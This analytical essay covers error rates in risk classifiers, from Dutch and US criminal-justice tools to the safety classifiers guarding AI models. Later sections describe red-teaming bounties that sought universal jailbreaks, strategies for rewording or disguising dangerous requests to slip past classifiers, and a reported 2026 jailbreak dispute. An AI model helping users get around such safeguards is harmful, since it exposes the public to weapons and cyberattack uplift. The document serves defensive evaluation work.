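The Dutch probation services advise judges and prosecutors on suspects and convicted people. From 2018 they used OxRec, a University of Oxford tool that predicts reoffending within two years from 13 facts about a person. It rates the risk of any new offence as low if it is below 30%, medium from 30% to 50%, and high above that. Staff used OxRec more than 43,500 times a year in 2023 and 2024, but never in the way its developers had intended.

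*Risicovol algoritmegebruik* ("Risky use of algorithms", 2026), a report by the Dutch justice inspectorate, describes the faults. The software had swapped the formulas for people in detention and people who weren't detained, which lowered the scores of detainees and raised everyone else's. It also used a weight of 0.512 instead of 0.571 for drug problems, and it treated everyone as free of severe mental illness because staff had no way to enter one.

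To estimate the effect, the inspectorate ran all 2.9 million possible combinations of answers through both the faulty and the intended calculation.

| Tier assigned | Any offence | Violent offence |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 78.8% | 94.2% |
| Too low | 14.4% | 4.2% |
| Too high | 6.7% | 1.7% |

The predicted probability was always at least slightly off, but usually not by enough to change the risk category. For example, a prediction of 35% that should have been 37% still falls in the medium category.

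Published reports gave two different totals. DutchNews.nl's *Probation service used error-ridden algorithms to assess risks* (2026) reported that the system "gets it wrong 20% of the time", a rounding of the 21% for any offence. The inspectorate's own press release, Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid's *Risky use of algorithms by probation services* (2026), said that about a quarter of the recommendations were wrong but did not show the calculation. One likely explanation is that the inspectorate counted cases where at least one of the two tiers was wrong. That share must lie between 21% and 27%, and would be about 26% if the two errors were independent.

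Both figures are shares of possible answer combinations, not of people. The simulation counts each combination once, however common it is among real clients, so multiplying 21% by 43,500 would not give the number of people placed in the wrong tier each year. "Wrong" means only that the tier differs from the one the intended formula would have given. In a Dutch test before the launch, OxRec was worse at distinguishing people who reoffended from those who didn't than it had been in Sweden, where researchers had developed it on prisoners from 2001 to 2009.

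It is even uncertain whether OxRec rated real clients too low more often than too high. The inspectorate and the press stressed that it mostly underestimated risk, which is true of 75% of the combinations for any offence. But three of OxRec's four options for length of detention are six months or longer, and the swap lowered scores for people detained that long and raised them for people who weren't detained. If most real clients weren't detained, OxRec may have overestimated risk more often than it underestimated it. The probation services could settle this by rerunning the simulation on their stored cases, which reflect the actual mix of clients.

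Two of the faults partly hid each other. The software wrongly treated people detained for less than six months as not detained, but because of the swap, they still got the correct formula. Fixing only the swap would have given them the wrong one. A developer who repairs one fault in a classifier therefore has to retest the whole path from input to tier, including for users who had no problem before.

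A test that simple would also have found the swap in 2018. Someone could have used the published formula to calculate the result for one imaginary detainee and compared it with the software's. The inspectorate found that the services had too few software tests to catch the errors.

The services fixed the swap in autumn 2025 and paused OxRec on February 12, 2026. The state secretary wrote to parliament that nobody can establish afterwards whether the errors changed any advice (Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid, *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering*, 2026). Staff had combined the score with their own judgment, and no record showed what they would have advised without the score. The director of the largest probation service told a television programme that she couldn't rule out that the tool had led to early releases or longer sentences,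 but thought this very unlikely.

### COMPAS and the conflict between fairness measures

PATTERN and OxRec both contained plain mistakes, but correct software couldn't have prevented the dispute over COMPAS, a US tool that scores defendants from 1 to 10. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published *Machine Bias*, which compared the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, with the charges they faced over the next two years. It counted a score of 5 or more as a prediction of reoffending.

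| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Precision | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica and Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, both had accurate figures. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased, because Black defendants who didn't reoffend were almost twice as likely as white ones to have a higher-risk score. Northpointe replied that a higher-risk score meant nearly the same thing for both groups, because about six in ten defendants in each group who got one went on to reoffend.

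The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed in 2017 why the two findings go together. Suppose a group has *N* people, and a share *p* of them will reoffend. The tool correctly flags *N* × *p* × (1 − FNR) of them, where FNR is the false negative rate. If the precision is PPV (short for positive predictive value), there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false flags for every correct one, so the number of false flags is

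*N* × *p* × (1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV.

Dividing this by the *N* × (1 − *p*) people who won't reoffend gives the false positive rate:

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

If two groups have the same precision and the same false negative rate but different base rates, only the first factor differs, so their false positive rates can't be equal. Take two groups of 1,000 people, with a precision of 60% and a false negative rate of 35% in both:

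| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Will reoffend | 500 | 400 |
| Correctly flagged | 325 | 260 |
| Wrongly flagged | 217 | 173 |
| Won't reoffend | 500 | 600 |
| False positive rate | 43% | 29% |

A harmless person in the first group is about one and a half times as likely to be flagged, although the tool has the same precision and catches the same share of reoffenders in both groups. To raise the second group's false positive rate to 43% while still catching 65% of its reoffenders, the tool would have to flag 87 more harmless people. Its precision for that group would then fall to 50%, so a flagged person in that group would be less likely to reoffend than one in the first.

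In Broward County, the false positive rate for Black defendants was 1.91 times the rate for white defendants. The formula splits this ratio into three factors that multiply together: 1.63 from the difference in base rates, 1.38 from the tool's higher catch rate among Black defendants, and 0.85 from its slightly better precision for Black defendants, which narrowed the gap. The base rates come from criminal charges, so uneven policing could have inflated the first factor, which is the largest.

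Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar result for scores in their 2016 paper *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. They considered three requirements: a score of 30% should mean a 30% risk in every group, people who reoffend should have the same average score in every group, and people who don't reoffend should also have the same average score in every group. They proved that a tool can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups reoffend at the same rate.

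Let *x* be the average score of people in a group who reoffend and *y* the average score of those who don't. If the scores are accurate as probabilities, the group's average score equals its base rate *p*, so *px* + (1 − *p*)*y* = *p*. This rearranges to *y* = *p*(1 − *x* + *y*). If two groups have the same *x* and *y* but different *p*, the equation can hold for both only if 1 − *x* + *y* = 0. Then *y* = 0 and *x* = 1, which means the scores predict perfectly.

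PATTERN's results for men and women show the conflict without any dispute about race. In the low tier for general reoffending, 31% of men and 34% of women reoffended. In the medium tier, 59% of men and 56% of women did. Reoffending rates within each tier were roughly the same for both sexes, but the false positive rate was 29% for men and 11% for women because far more men scored above the cutoff.

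The conflict remains even when danger is very rare. When the base rate *p* is tiny, the false positive rate in the formula is nearly proportional to it. In the running example, the base rate is 0.001% and the false positive rate is 0.05%. If security testers sent dangerous requests twice as often, and the classifier had the same precision and catch rate for them, it would wrongly flag 0.1% of their harmless requests. That is still a small share, but penalties for repeated flags would magnify the difference.

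A developer should therefore choose which measure to equalise based on what a flag does. If a flag causes harm directly, by blocking work or adding to a penalty, the case for equal false positive rates is strongest, because false positives harm honest users. If it only sends a request to a human reviewer, the case for equal precision is stronger, because the reviewer needs flags to be equally reliable whoever sent the request. A more accurate classifier also eases the conflict between the two measures. In the worked example, raising precision from 60% to 90% without missing more reoffenders would reduce the two false positive rates to 7% and 5%.

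### Errors that nobody can observe

Every figure in the COMPAS dispute depends on knowing who reoffended. When a judge keeps a defendant in jail, no one can observe whether that person would have committed a crime if released, so a mistaken detention leaves no evidence of the mistake. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the judge's decision determines which outcomes get recorded.

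Suppose a tool rates 1,000 defendants as high risk. Judges detain 800 and release 200, of whom 60 reoffend. This 30% rate may not hold for all high-risk defendants, because the judges probably released the people who seemed safest, for reasons that aren't in the data, such as a relative who came to court. Based on the data alone, the rate if all 1,000 were released could be anywhere from 6%, if none of the detained people would have reoffended, to 86%, if all of them would have.

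Comparing judges can narrow this range. Where courts assign cases more or less at random, strict and lenient judges see similar defendants, and the lenient ones release people the strict ones would have held. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues used these differences to study bail in New York in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018). The method provides no evidence about defendants whom every judge detains.

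PATTERN's 2024 review mostly avoids the problem because it covers people who left prison before the Bureau began using the tool. Researchers calculated their scores afterwards, so the tier could not have affected what happened to them. With later groups, if people in the lower tiers get out earlier and reoffend less, it could be because the tool predicted their risk accurately or because the earlier release reduced their reoffending.

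For AI requests, most of the hidden errors are dangerous requests that the service answers. A developer who trains a new classifier only on requests that the old one flagged therefore has a selective labels problem, because the training data will contain none of the old classifier's misses.

A court could test its risk scores by releasing a few high-risk defendants at random, but that would put other people at risk. An AI service can run a similar experiment when mistakes would do little harm, for example by letting the strongest model answer a random 1% of flagged homework questions. It can't do this for weapons requests, so it has to rely on expert judgments of the text instead of real outcomes.

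### When people overrule the score

Agencies often defend these tools by saying that a person makes the final decision. The protection this gives depends on how often people disagree with the score and whether they are right when they do.

Dutch probation officers' final judgment matched OxRec's tier in 78% of cases. For three other tools, which the services use for men suspected or convicted of sexual offences, the figure was 82%. This agreement doesn't prove that staff copied the scores, since two people who read the same file will often agree. The way the services introduced OxRec is more concerning. Their software displayed the result immediately before officers entered their own conclusion, and officers had to give reasons for departing from the score. A training podcast told officers that their judgment without the tool was as reliable as a coin toss, and advised them to consider changing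 their judgment if the score was a point or two from the tier they had in mind.

Five officers the inspectorate interviewed gave the score as much weight as their own view. Some said it saved them thinking and explaining, but others said they still wrote a full justification and felt free to disagree with the score.

Staff overrode the software in the remaining 22% of cases, or about 9,600 times a year. The software got 21% of tiers wrong, but the similar percentages are a coincidence, and nobody has checked whether the overrides fell on the same cases, so we can't conclude that staff caught the errors. To find out whether reviewers add anything, a service should have them record their own judgment before they see the score, at least for a random sample. Comparing that judgment with the one they make after seeing the score shows how much the score influences them, and later outcomes show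 which judgment was better.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), a study of US bail decisions by Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang, found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of those judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm. This is a good reason to measure reviewers individually and find out what the best ones notice. It doesn't show that AI services should remove human review, since an appeal can bring in new evidence.

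Melissa Hamilton, a law professor who studies risk assessment, told NPR that PATTERN may be worth saving because the alternative is the gut instinct of flawed people. Aamra Ahmad of the American Civil Liberties Union argued in the same report that no technical fix could make the tool safe and fair. Hamilton's comparison is the right one, but it requires error rates for both PATTERN and staff. Few agencies have measured their staff's error rates as carefully as PATTERN's have been measured.

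### Where the comparison with AI requests fails

False alarms and missed dangers both have different consequences in prisons and in AI systems. A prisoner in a higher risk tier earns about 60 fewer days of credit for a year in programmes, while a user whose request is wrongly flagged often gets a somewhat weaker answer. But one missed request for help with a biological weapon could harm far more people than one person's new offence usually does. An AI developer therefore can't use a cut-point that suits a prison to decide where to put its own threshold.

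The volumes differ even more. An AI service with 10 million requests a day handles as many cases in six or seven minutes as the Dutch probation services assess with OxRec in a year. Probation officers can interview each person and write a report, but an AI service can send only a tiny share of its requests to human reviewers. The AI service's base rate is also thousands of times lower. Almost half of the men in PATTERN's latest review reoffended, so a moderately accurate tool could be right about most of those it flagged. At a base rate of 0.001%, a classifier with PATTERN's error rates for men would flag 29% of all requests, and only about one flag in 41,000 would be correct.

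Outcomes are easier to observe in criminal justice than in AI, despite gaps in the data. Arrest records let researchers follow 40,000 people for three years and calculate false positive and false negative rates. An AI developer usually has only labels that describe the request, with no record of what happened afterward.

Finally, people can't easily manipulate most of what PATTERN measures. Prisoners can't change their age or criminal record, and the main ways to lower a score, such as finishing courses and staying out of trouble, are things the prison wants them to do. A lower score usually went with a lower risk. Among men with more than one assessment, 35.5% of those who moved to a lower tier for general reoffending were arrested again or returned to prison, compared with 47.4% of those who stayed in the same tier and 64.8% of those who moved up. But someone who wants dangerous help from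 an AI service can reword the request in seconds, see whether the stronger model answers, and try again until the score drops, without becoming any less dangerous.

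## Testing against users who try to reach a lower tier

A false negative rate measured on ordinary traffic mostly reflects people who write a request once and accept the result. If a classifier misses 5% of dangerous requests at random, someone who tries 20 unrelated wordings has a 64% chance of getting at least one through, and someone who learns from each failure will do better. Once a wording works, they can reuse it, so the classifier may then miss nearly everything they send.

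### A spam filter with a 100% miss rate

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, measured how much a filter's error rates can change when senders adapt. They trained a standard spam filter on a mailing list's archive, treating a wrongly flagged message as ten times as bad as a missed spam message. Then they simulated a spammer who knew exactly how the filter worked. Each change to a message took one point off the spammer's score and getting it through added 20, so the spammer would make up to about 20 changes.

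| Test | Spam missed (of 481) | Legitimate emails flagged (of 2,412) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard filter, ordinary mail | 94 | 2 |
| Standard filter, spammer adapts | 481 | 2 |
| Adversary-aware filter, spammer adapts | 93 | 0 |

The false negative rate rose from 20% to 100% without any change to the filter. The false positive rate stayed the same because honest senders had no reason to alter their emails, so a developer who tracked only false positives would have missed the increase in false negatives.

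The adversary-aware filter recovered by estimating, for each innocent-looking email, which spam messages the spammer would have turned into that email, and adding up their probabilities. This requires a good estimate of the spammer's costs and assumes that the spammer is still trying to beat the old filter. When Dalvi and colleagues let both sides keep adapting, the filter's performance kept alternating between two levels.

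### Why the threshold moves

Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues studied a more general game in *Strategic Classification* (2015). A player called Jury publishes a classifier. A second player, Contestant, sees it and can change their input before Jury classifies it, but does so only if a better result is worth more than the effort or expense of the change. Jury therefore has to choose the classifier that will be most accurate after Contestant has reacted to it.

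Suppose a classifier gives 1,000 harmless requests risk scores spread evenly between 0 and 0.8, and 100 dangerous ones scores spread evenly between 0.6 and 1. If nobody rewords a request to lower its score, a threshold of 0.6 catches every dangerous request and wrongly flags 250 harmless ones. But if lowering a score by 0.1 takes ten minutes of rewording, and attackers give up after 20 minutes, they can get any dangerous request that scores below 0.8 under the threshold. The classifier then misses half of the dangerous requests, and the developer has to lower the threshold to 0.4 to catch them all again.

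| Threshold | Who adapts | Dangerous requests missed (of 100) | Harmless requests flagged (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | Nobody | 0 | 250 |
| 0.6 | Attackers | 50 | 250 |
| 0.4 | Attackers | 0 | 500 |
| 0.4 | Everyone | 0 | 250 |

Each time the threshold is lowered by 0.1, from 0.6 down to 0.4, the classifier catches 25 more dangerous requests and flags 125 more harmless ones. If missing a dangerous request is more than five times as bad as flagging a harmless one, the best threshold is therefore 0.6 when attackers don't adapt and 0.4 when they do.

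In the last row, honest users also spend up to 20 minutes rewording. False flags return to 250, but another 250 people spend an average of ten minutes each getting an answer they used to get immediately, and the service's flag rate doesn't measure that time.

Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, define social burden as the average effort that people who deserve a good result would need to get one, whether or not they make the effort. In the example, it rises from 2.5 minutes per harmless request to 10. They proved, for a broad class of cost functions, that if a classifier performs better against people who adapt than the one that would be best if nobody adapted, it also imposes a greater burden. They also showed that the burden can fall more heavily on disadvantaged groups. For instance, a user writing in a second language may need longer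 to find wording that passes.

They recommend considering thresholds between the two extremes. That is sensible for minor harms, but a developer guarding against biological weapons will probably want the stricter end. Even a strict threshold can fail if attackers have enough to gain. In the example, an attacker willing to spend an hour could lower a score by 0.6, and the developer would have to flag every request to stop them. Making scores harder to lower is a better remedy. If each 0.1 took 20 minutes instead of ten, a threshold of 0.5 would stop the original attackers and flag 375 harmless requests instead of 500.

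The theory depends heavily on how it models costs. Hardt and colleagues found an efficient way to learn a nearly optimal classifier for one family of cost functions, but showed that the general problem is computationally intractable. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) calls that family unrealistic because moving between any two inputs must be free in at least one direction. Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt, in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*, criticise the assumption that everyone is rational and fully informed, because it predicts sudden jumps in behaviour that researchers often don't observe. The example has such a jump at exactly 20 minutes, but real attackers have very different budgets.

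Without those assumptions, we can still draw the weaker conclusion that error rates measured under one threshold may not hold after a developer moves it. *Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021) points out that the classifier itself causes the change in the data. Moving the threshold therefore changes which requests people send.

Keeping the threshold secret helps only for a while. As Hardt and colleagues note, details leak, and outsiders can often work out a classifier's rules from its decisions.

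### Changing the wording or changing the request

A user can lower their risk score without cheating. Hardt and colleagues give the example of a school that admits children partly by the number of books at home, because children with more books tend to do better. Parents could raise the score by filling an attic with unread books, which wouldn't help the child, but a child who read the books might become a better student.

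Miller, Milli and Hardt (2020), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, call a change gaming if it affects only the score, and improvement if it also affects the quality that the score is meant to measure. *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) extends the theory to cases where a change in the input can change the correct label.

Disguising a question about how to make a toxin doesn't change its correct tier, because the user is still asking how to make it. If the user instead asks how doctors treat poisoning, that is a different request and belongs in a lower tier. The service should answer that request even if it flagged the user's first question. An evaluator therefore has to label each version by what the user is asking for, and check whether the answer contains the restricted information.

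A second attempt after a flag is also weak evidence of bad intent. About 98% of the flags in the running example are mistakes, so if every flagged user reworded their request once, about 98% of the second attempts would come from honest users.

Disguising a request takes time and can also make the answer worse. *Constitutional Classifiers++* tested Claude Opus 4 on graduate-level science questions with two kinds of disguise that had worked against older classifiers. The model's accuracy fell from 74% to 49% with one and to 32% with the other. The gap between the two results suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

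### What the red-teamers found

The same researchers built four classifier systems and paid outsiders to attack each one in turn. Participants got access to a guarded model and eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They had to find a single method that would get detailed answers to as many questions as possible. The top reward was $25,000 to $35,000, depending on the campaign.

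AI graders compared each answer with one from a model without safeguards. An answer counted if it earned at least half as many points for detail as that model's answer. A method that worked on six or more of the eight questions was a "high-risk vulnerability", and one that worked on all eight was a universal jailbreak.

| System | Queries | High-risk findings | Findings per 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
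| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 |
| Single exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 |
| Cascade of two language models | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 |
| Probe, then combined score | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 |

Four of the 13 findings against the first system were universal, and participants reported spending an average of 27 hours on each of those four. The exchange classifier had one universal jailbreak, which took 100 hours. Bounty participants found none for the two cascades. An estimated 1,736 hours of attacks on the last system produced one high-risk finding, which took 30 hours.

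The ranking is plausible but is based on very few findings. If the last system had been as easy to break as the first, 198,000 queries would have produced between three and four findings on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The systems also didn't all guard the same model, and the researchers changed the test for the two cascades, replacing four of the eight questions and paying relatively more for universal jailbreaks.

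Time to first finding is even harder to compare, because the fastest of 13 findings will usually be much quicker than a single one. If findings took 30 hours on average and varied like waiting times between random events, the fastest of 13 would take a little over two hours on average. The 30 hours for the last system is therefore not strong evidence that it was harder to attack, even though the fastest finding against each of the others took less time. For this reason, the researchers use findings per query as their main measure.

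### Why effort is a different quantity

Most of the 198,000 queries were failed steps in a search, and the one finding was a method that its discoverer could use again. The ratio of findings to queries, 0.0005%, therefore does not measure the last system's false negative rate.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* also contains a figure much closer to a false negative rate. In a test on saved exchanges from earlier red-teaming, roughly 1.4% of attacks succeeded against the best probe. Such a test is useful for comparing designs without new red-teaming, because every design faces the same attacks. But the attacks are fixed, so the result doesn't show how long a person would need to find one that works against the new classifier.

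Test results depend heavily on the testers' skill. Bounty participants made 569,000 queries without finding a universal jailbreak for the cascade of two language models. Experts outside the programme found some, using automated tools and substantial effort. Reporting only the bounty result would have made the system look stronger than it was.

How long the testing lasts matters too. By the rule of three, finding no universal jailbreak in 1,736 hours gives an upper bound of about one per 580 hours of similar work. If the true rate is *λ* findings per hour and stays constant, the chance of at least one finding in *T* hours is

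1 − e^(−*λT*).

At that upper bound, one person working for a month (160 hours) would have a 24% chance of success, and ten people would have a 94% chance between them. The real rate may be far lower, but the test can't rule out a rate this high.

The size of the reward affects who takes part. If participants find one universal jailbreak per 580 hours of combined work, a $35,000 prize pays an average of about $60 an hour. A security expert may be able to earn more elsewhere, and a government or criminal group could value the jailbreak at far more than the prize.

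In some ways, the test is harder on the classifier than real use would be. A real attacker might lose their account long before sending thousands of suspicious requests, and wouldn't have a grader's rubric to work from. But someone who needs only one answer may not care whether their method works on five other questions. A red-teaming result should therefore come with the testers' skills, tools and access, the hours they spent, the reward, and the definition of success.

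### Amazon's report on Fable 5

The definition of success became a political issue in June 2026. Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9. According to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), its own staff, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private organisations had spent thousands of hours red-teaming the model before then. None of them had found a universal jailbreak. Within days of the release, Amazon researchers found a way around the cybersecurity safeguards.

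*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the finding. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned it to White House officials on a call about another subject, and also spoke to the treasury secretary. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) reports that at least five other companies also called senior officials.

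On the afternoon of June 12, the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic objected, and a letter imposing export controls arrived shortly after 5 p.m. The controls barred foreign nationals from using either model without government approval, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone that evening. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30. Access began returning the next day.

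Anthropic argues that the method was a minor jailbreak that reached only low-risk behaviour inside the safety margin. Weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and all eight models that Anthropic tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the report's one exploit demonstration.

Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation, largely agreed. She told Axios that the researchers had asked questions any normal defender would ask, and that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report.

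Herrera and Nolan write that officials disagreed, maintaining that the bypass unlocked dangerous capabilities. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had been "overly confident" and had dismissed the finding as isolated when it should have fixed the problem or paused access. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) made the simpler criticism that Anthropic had promised guardrails against cyberattacks and people got past them within days.

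Part of the disagreement is over what counts as a jailbreak. Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Disputes Jailbreak Claim Against Claude Fable 5*, which covers a researcher's separate claim, says that developers tend to mean a complete and reliable bypass, while many researchers mean any method that produces restricted output.

Anthropic's comparison is good evidence about the vulnerabilities in the report but weaker evidence about the method. If the researchers tried the method only on easy targets, less capable models would match the results anyway. Testing it on flaws that only a Mythos-class model can find would be more informative. Anthropic says the method didn't expose that capability, but it hasn't published such a test, and the officials haven't published evidence that the method did expose it.

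The exploit code also fits poorly with Anthropic's account. Anthropic's rules put writing exploits in the high-risk dual-use category, which Fable 5 was supposed to block. By those rules the classifier made an error, even if the error did little harm.

### The cost of the repair

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards. Anthropic says the researchers considered both extraordinarily strong.

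The 99% is the catch rate for one known method, so it doesn't measure how long someone would need to find another. The fix also caused more false flags for honest programmers, though Anthropic hasn't said how many. Moussouris had warned that any fix would make the model less useful to defenders, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). In September, Anthropic allowed Fable 5.1 to look for vulnerabilities anyway, which suggests that the company still considered most of the blocked behaviour low-risk.

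Officials had reportedly wanted guardrails that nobody could bypass, a standard that many security experts say no current model can meet. Anthropic instead aims to ensure that jailbreaks either are narrow or take a lot of resources to produce. The think tank CNAS (2026) similarly holds that a classifier's boundary will always be exploitable, but that developers can make attacks as difficult as possible. It recommends that the government set up a process for receiving jailbreak reports, judging their severity and choosing a proportionate response.

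### Scoring a jailbreak

Anthropic published a draft scale for making that judgment, developed with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Assessors score a jailbreak on four axes and add up the scores.

| Axis | Low score | High score |
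|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | Gives expert-level results or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | Works on a single vulnerability | Works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | Needs skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Is already public |

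Red-teaming hours mostly help score the last two axes, and a method's scores on those axes can differ widely. One expert may need 100 hours to find a method that anyone can then use in a minute. Publishing such a method raises its discoverability score even if the model doesn't change.

If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0. Otherwise the total sets a level that assessors may raise but not lower. They might raise it if the jailbreak has exposed a critical flaw in widely used software, if no quick fix exists, or if the jailbreak is more dangerous when combined with others.

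A jailbreak's capability gain depends on the date. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw then would have been serious, but the same jailbreak today would be CJS-0 because every scanner can detect it. This is reasonable, but it means that the most permissive widely available model helps set the baseline for everyone. If one company releases a powerful model with weak safeguards, jailbreaks of its competitors' models will get lower scores.

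The first axis would also have decided the dispute over Fable 5. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's method gave little or no capability gain, so it would score at or near CJS-0 however easy it was to use. On the officials' view, it could have scored high on several axes. With a shared scale, the two sides could have seen which fact they disagreed about, but they would still have needed an independent party to test it. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* looks for lessons in CVSS, the scoring system that security teams have used for software vulnerabilities for two decades.

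The scale leaves out the harm a fix does. Suppose a retrained classifier adds false flags on 0.1% of a service's 2 million daily coding requests. Those 2,000 interruptions a day may be acceptable for closing a CJS-4 jailbreak but are too many for closing a CJS-0 one. A developer would need to estimate this figure before deploying the fix, using the same rule that set the original threshold.

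## What can be guaranteed about the error rates

A developer who retrains a classifier to block a jailbreak has to set its threshold again, and may want to promise that the new version will miss no more than, say, 1% of dangerous requests. Statisticians have ways to choose a threshold from a labelled sample so that this promise can be proved. The proofs hold however accurate the classifier is, and one of them needs only 99 examples. But they all assume that future requests will resemble the sample, and attackers have an incentive to send requests that don't.

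### A cap that holds with high confidence

If the threshold is set so that the classifier misses 1% of a collected sample of dangerous requests, there is about an even chance that it will miss more than 1% in real traffic, because the sample may happen to contain easier requests. In *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)*, Tong, Feng and Li (2016) simulated 1,000 data sets and set each threshold to keep one error rate at or below 5% in the sample. The true rate was below 5% for only about half of the classifiers.

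Their own method can fail by chance. To cap the share of dangerous requests that the classifier misses, the developer scores *n* dangerous requests that were kept out of its training. The strictest choice is to set the threshold at the lowest of these scores, so that the classifier catches all *n*.

Let α be the cap, here 1%. The true miss rate exceeds 1% only if none of the *n* examples came from the lowest-scoring 1% of all dangerous requests. Each example has a 1 − α chance of coming from elsewhere, so the chance that all of them do is (1 − α)ⁿ. To keep this chance at or below δ, the developer needs

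(1 − α)ⁿ ≤ δ, or *n* ≥ log δ / log(1 − α).

For a 1% cap at 95% confidence (δ = 5%), the formula gives 298.1, so the developer needs 299 dangerous examples. The rule of three, solved for the sample size, gives about the same number (3 / 0.01 = 300).

With a larger sample, the developer can set a higher threshold that misses a few of the examples. If the classifier misses *k* of them, the chance that the true rate exceeds α is at most

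Σ C(*n*, *i*) αⁱ (1 − α)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from *i* = 0 to *k*.

| Misses allowed in the sample | Examples needed for a 1% cap at 95% confidence | Share of the sample missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 0% |
| 1 | 473 | 0.21% |
| 2 | 628 | 0.32% |
| 10 | about 1,700 | 0.59% |

Extra examples reduce false flags because the threshold no longer has to be low enough to catch everything. Raising the confidence to 99% takes only 459 examples, but lowering the cap to 0.1% takes 2,995. Capping the false positive rate at 0.05% takes 5,990 harmless requests, which a large service receives in under a minute.

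Tong and colleagues also describe a version for three classes, which caps the error for the most serious class first and then for the second most serious. Each class needs its own sample, so a service with two dangerous tiers would need 299 examples of each. The confidence that both caps hold would be at least 90%.

A single wrong label can make the service flag far more harmless requests. If one of the 299 examples is really harmless, it may have the lowest score and lower the threshold to a level that ordinary requests reach. The cap on misses would still hold. *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision* (2021) finds that the original method is too cautious when labels contain errors, and adjusts the choice of threshold to compensate.

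### A cap on the average

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, make a weaker promise that takes fewer examples. If the classifier misses *m* of the *n* dangerous examples at a given threshold, their rule picks the highest threshold at which

(*m* + 1)/(*n* + 1) ≤ α.

The extra 1 on top counts the next dangerous request, which nobody has seen yet, as a miss. The proof is short:

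1. Add the next dangerous request to the sample, and let *T* be the highest threshold at which the classifier misses no more than a share α of all *n* + 1.
2. The developer can't calculate *T*, but the rule never picks a higher threshold, because it already assumes the worst about the new request.
3. Lowering a threshold never adds a miss, so the new request is no more likely to get through under the rule than at *T*.
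4. *T* depends on the whole group of *n* + 1 requests and not on which came last. If every order is equally likely, the last request is a miss at *T* with a probability equal to the share missed, which is at most α.

With no misses in the sample, the rule requires 1/(*n* + 1) ≤ 1%, so *n* must be at least 99. With fewer examples, the only threshold that meets the guarantee flags everything.

The third step fails for measures such as precision, which can rise or fall as the threshold drops. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that for such measures the true loss can be close to its maximum even when the developer follows the rule. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) describes one repair, which replaces each example's loss with the worst loss it would have at any threshold at least as strict. This restores the proof but makes the threshold more cautious.

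The 1% is an average over all the samples the developer might have drawn. A threshold set from any one sample can miss more than 1%.

| Method | Dangerous examples | Misses allowed | Average miss rate | Chance that the true rate exceeds 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on the average | 99 | 0 | 1% | 37% |
| Cap on the average | 999 | 9 | 1% | 46% |
| Cap at 95% confidence | 299 | 0 | 0.33% | 5% |
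| Cap at 99% confidence | 459 | 0 | 0.22% | 1% |

When the cap applies only to the average miss rate, more data reduces how far the true rate goes over the cap, but not how often. About one in 20 samples of size 99 leads to a true miss rate above 3%, and about one in 20 samples of size 999 leads to a rate above 1.6%. Angelopoulos and colleagues saw similar variation when they used their method to find tumours in images with a cap of 10%. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the miss rate averaged 9.87% with a standard deviation of 1.14 points, so many of the splits probably went over 10%.

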